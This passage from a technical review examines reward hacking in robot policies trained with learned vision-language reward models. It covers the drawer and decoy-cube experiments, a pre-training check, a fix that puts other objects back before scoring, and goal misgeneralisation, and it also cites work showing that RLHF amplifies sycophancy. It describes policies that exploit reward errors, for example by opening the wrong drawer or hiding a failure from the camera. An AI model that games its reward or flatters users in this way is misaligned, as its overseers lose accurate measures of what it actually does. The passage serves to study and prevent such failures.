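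Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the same condition for language models trained on human preferences. Under weak optimisation, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. When answers are split into two groups, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the initial share of one group. In this model, a behaviour that never occurs can't grow, though real training can create new behaviour.

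The drawer task's averages illustrate the rule. Suppose every rollout in a group earned the same reward and $\beta$ were 0.5.

| | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial share | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| Reward | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Multiplier $e^{r/0.5}$ | 3.60 | 3.39 | 1.43 |
| New share | 30% | 23% | 47% |

This illustration does not model the actual training run. Real rewards vary within each group, and the value of $\beta$ is only an example, so the resemblance to the measured outcome (27%, 25% and 48%) is partly luck.

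Luo and colleagues' own calculation used the reward of each of the 512 initial attempts and set $\beta$ so that the average reward rose as much as it did in training. For Robometer, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the eight runs averaged increases of 10.0 and 10.2. For some other rewards, the predicted changes were far from the actual size. With a success classifier trained on simulator labels, the calculation predicted a 33-point gain in success, twice the gain from training. The model is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

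Stronger optimisation can turn the rise in success rate into a fall. For the second starting policy, the learned reward averaged 0.70 for wrong-object failures and 0.63 for successes. The next table repeats the illustration for that policy with constant rewards.

| $\beta$ | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 30% | 35% |
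| 0.1 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both increase as they replace low-scoring failures. Once those are gone, wrong-object failures can increase only by replacing successes. Someone who stopped training while success was still rising would therefore see no warning of the later decline. Luo and colleagues observed this later stage in a simpler setup, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion policy. In two GRPO runs, wrong-object failures rose from 8 and 14 of 64 attempts to 54 and 53, while successes fell from 12 and 10 to 4 in each.

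### Predicting the effect before training

The rule uses only rollouts of the initial policy, so it can predict the effect before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, where the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The demonstrations had stacked the decoy half the time, and the initial policy picked a cube mainly by its position. An attempt that stacks the decoy therefore replaces one that stacks the target, so the rule must compare its reward with the reward for target stacks, not with the average over all attempts.

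Robometer gave higher scores for stacking the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. When that cube was a decoy of nearly the same red as the target, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training with Robometer would increase decoy stacks, and they rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. Training on true success eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, the target received the higher scores for the second position, and training with Robometer also eliminated decoy stacks.

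In a third arrangement, the target was back in the first position, but the decoy was blue in half the attempts. Robometer gave blue decoy stacks a low score, and the policy behaved the same way with both colours, so the target had the higher average score. The decoy stacks again disappeared, even with the near-red decoy.

The check consists of four steps:

1. Run the initial policy on the test scenes.
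2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with, and expect them to increase if theirs is higher.

The table shows all nine tests. An asterisk marks the two predictions that Luo and colleagues made after training instead of before it.

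| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, competing attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase* | 17% → 20% |
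| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, two decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were right. In the drawer test with the re-rendered reward, the rise from 14% to 16% is within the margin of error and no larger than the rise under true completion. But the nine tests cover only two tasks, and several share an initial policy.

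They also depend on choosing the right attempts for comparison. In the stacking test with the target in the second position, the mean over all attempts was 0.34. Comparing the decoy stacks' 0.52 with that mean would have predicted an increase in decoy stacks, but they disappeared. The same comparison would have wrongly predicted an increase in the test with two decoy colours. Luo and colleagues knew how the policy chose a cube and fixed their predictions in advance. Someone with an unfamiliar policy would first have to find out which behaviours replace each other.

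The check needs outcome labels for one batch of attempts, which ranged from 120 to 512 attempts in these studies. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can assign them by watching the videos. On videos of the physical arm, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all its trials, so the check would also have given a warning there. Someone also has to think of each bad outcome beforehand. A reward that passes the check for opening the wrong drawer could still favour attempts in which the gripper blocks the camera, if nobody made that a category.

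### Putting the other objects back

The repair removes the credit the policy earns for moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each attempt, the program restores the simulator's state for the eight frames that Robometer will see. It returns every unnamed object to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer with the original instruction. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show both the upper and middle drawers closed.

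On the drawer task, this reduced the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes stayed nearly unchanged at 0.61. Training with the new reward raised success by 14.1 points, about as much as training with true completion as the reward, but did not clearly change wrong-object failures. Decoy stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement where they had reached 69%, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained with the new reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

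Two controls show that the fix depends on returning the objects. When the program rendered the images again without moving anything, the old problem recurred in both tasks, and in two of three stacking runs success fell from 24 of 128 attempts to one. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. Training with this rule reduced the number of successful drawer attempts from 88 to 25, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer.

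The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene, and a list of the objects each instruction names. In the drawer task, such a simulator could measure directly how far the middle drawer opened, so the repair is more useful for goals that are hard to program, where the simulator tracks the position of every object but nobody has written a test for success. It might do harm if a task requires the robot to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as opening a cupboard to fetch a cup.

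Outcome labels can also help avoid this problem. Luo and colleagues trained the success classifier mentioned above on 384 labelled drawer attempts and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. For the second starting policy, this raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier alone did equally well, so Robometer added nothing measurable to that result.

### Perceived and true success

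Most of the policies in these experiments could already do the task some of the time. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) instead studied robots that started with random actions and whose only reward was a model's score. The model, SOLE-R1, is a VLM with 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals, it writes a short explanation of what has changed in the video and then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks, compared with seven tasks when GPT-5 was the reward model.

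For each task, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success with true success. Perceived success is the highest progress the model predicted in each attempt, averaged over attempts, and true success is the same average for the true reward. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the reward was too flat or too noisy to learn from. GPT-5 and the Gemini models mostly failed through reward hacking, whereas in most of SOLE-R1's failures both measures were low. In a manual review of 100 rollouts, the main error was an imagined success in 42% of cases for GPT-5, 38% for Gemini 3 Pro and 9% for SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as the moment a button goes down. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the latest ones.

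Training on realistic failures was important in helping SOLE-R1 resist exploitation. Schroeder and colleagues created these failures by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations, which left the robot near the goal without achieving it. A version trained without them, but still with videos that partly ran backwards, was much easier to exploit. Robots earned high scores by hovering near an object or hiding the failure from the camera. Removing the written explanations instead made the reward flatter and learning slower.

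A comparison of perceived and true success would probably have missed the drawer problem, because training with Robometer raised both Robometer's average score, by 0.137, and true success, by 10.2 points. Training on true completion also raised Robometer's score, by 0.062. An average over all attempts can't show that some of the extra score came from the wrong drawer. The method by Schroeder and colleagues is good at finding rewards that teach entirely the wrong behavior, but detecting the drawer problem requires counting each kind of failure separately.

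### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

The evidence that accuracy helps is fairly good. Lee and colleagues found a correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it. Liang and colleagues compared three versions of Robometer in simulation, and the version that ranked successes and failures best also led to the fastest learning on both tasks they tried.

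However, Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Whether a small error can cause large regret depends on what the data covers and how far the policy can move away from that data.

Suppose, for example, that a policy makes a single choice and the best outcome has a true reward of 0.9. The reward model scores everything correctly except one kind of failure, which should get 0 but gets 1. If that failure makes up 0.1% of the data, the average error is 0.001. A policy that maximises the learned reward will still choose the failure every time, and its regret will be 0.9. The same can happen at any average error above zero if the failure is rare enough in the data.

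The guarantee returns if the data covers everything the policy could do. If each outcome makes up at least a share $m$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on any single outcome is at most $\varepsilon/m$. The policy can overrate its choice by that much and underrate the best outcome by that much, so

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{m}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 0.01$, the regret is at most 0.2. For a robot with a camera, $m$ is practically zero, because no dataset contains every possible video.

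A KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ also limits the damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty produces no rollout more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the initial policy did. Its average reward error is therefore at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times the initial policy's. That factor is 7.4 for $\beta = 0.5$ but about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, so the bound soon offers little protection as the penalty is weakened.

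The theorem is consistent with the experiments because it concerns what can happen, while Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues measured what did happen on a few tasks. Robometer is consistent with both, since it did improve the drawer policy. But the experiments don't show that a policy trained with an accurate reward model has learned only the right behaviour, because they measured success without distinguishing between kinds of failure.

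The drawer problem is also easier to detect than the one in the theorem. Opening the wrong drawer was a common outcome before training, and a separate average for it was enough to reveal the error. A failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts would probably not appear in a batch of 120. Detecting such rare failures requires continued checks of what the policy does as it changes, using measurements that don't come from the reward model.

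### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal even when every reward it received was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The agent had never been rewarded for reaching the end without the coin, but going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level.

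This is goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which excludes agents that fail because they lack the ability. Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking. Running past the coin scores 0, so the reward was right and the policy generalised wrongly. Robometer, however, gives opening the upper drawer an average score of 0.61, so the policy learned behaviour that Robometer wrongly rewarded.

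The remedies therefore differ. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels. More varied scenes would not help the drawer policy if Robometer still rewarded the wrong drawer in each one.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few unusual levels may or may not be enough. Suppose a mouse must find cheese that is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels, and the return in each level lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so if training stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible return, it could stop with this policy. The paper's alternative is to let an adversary choose the levels where the policy's regret is highest. The adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner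 until always going there no longer earns a high return. The paper proves that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its return is within the same margin of the best possible on any mixture of levels it meets later. In the experiments, practical versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training, though not in every case.

The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in those unusual levels, a condition Robometer would not meet. Its average score for opening the upper drawer is only 0.03 lower than for opening the middle one (0.61 versus 0.64), so an adversary relying on these scores would gain almost nothing by choosing scenes where the policy opens the wrong drawer.
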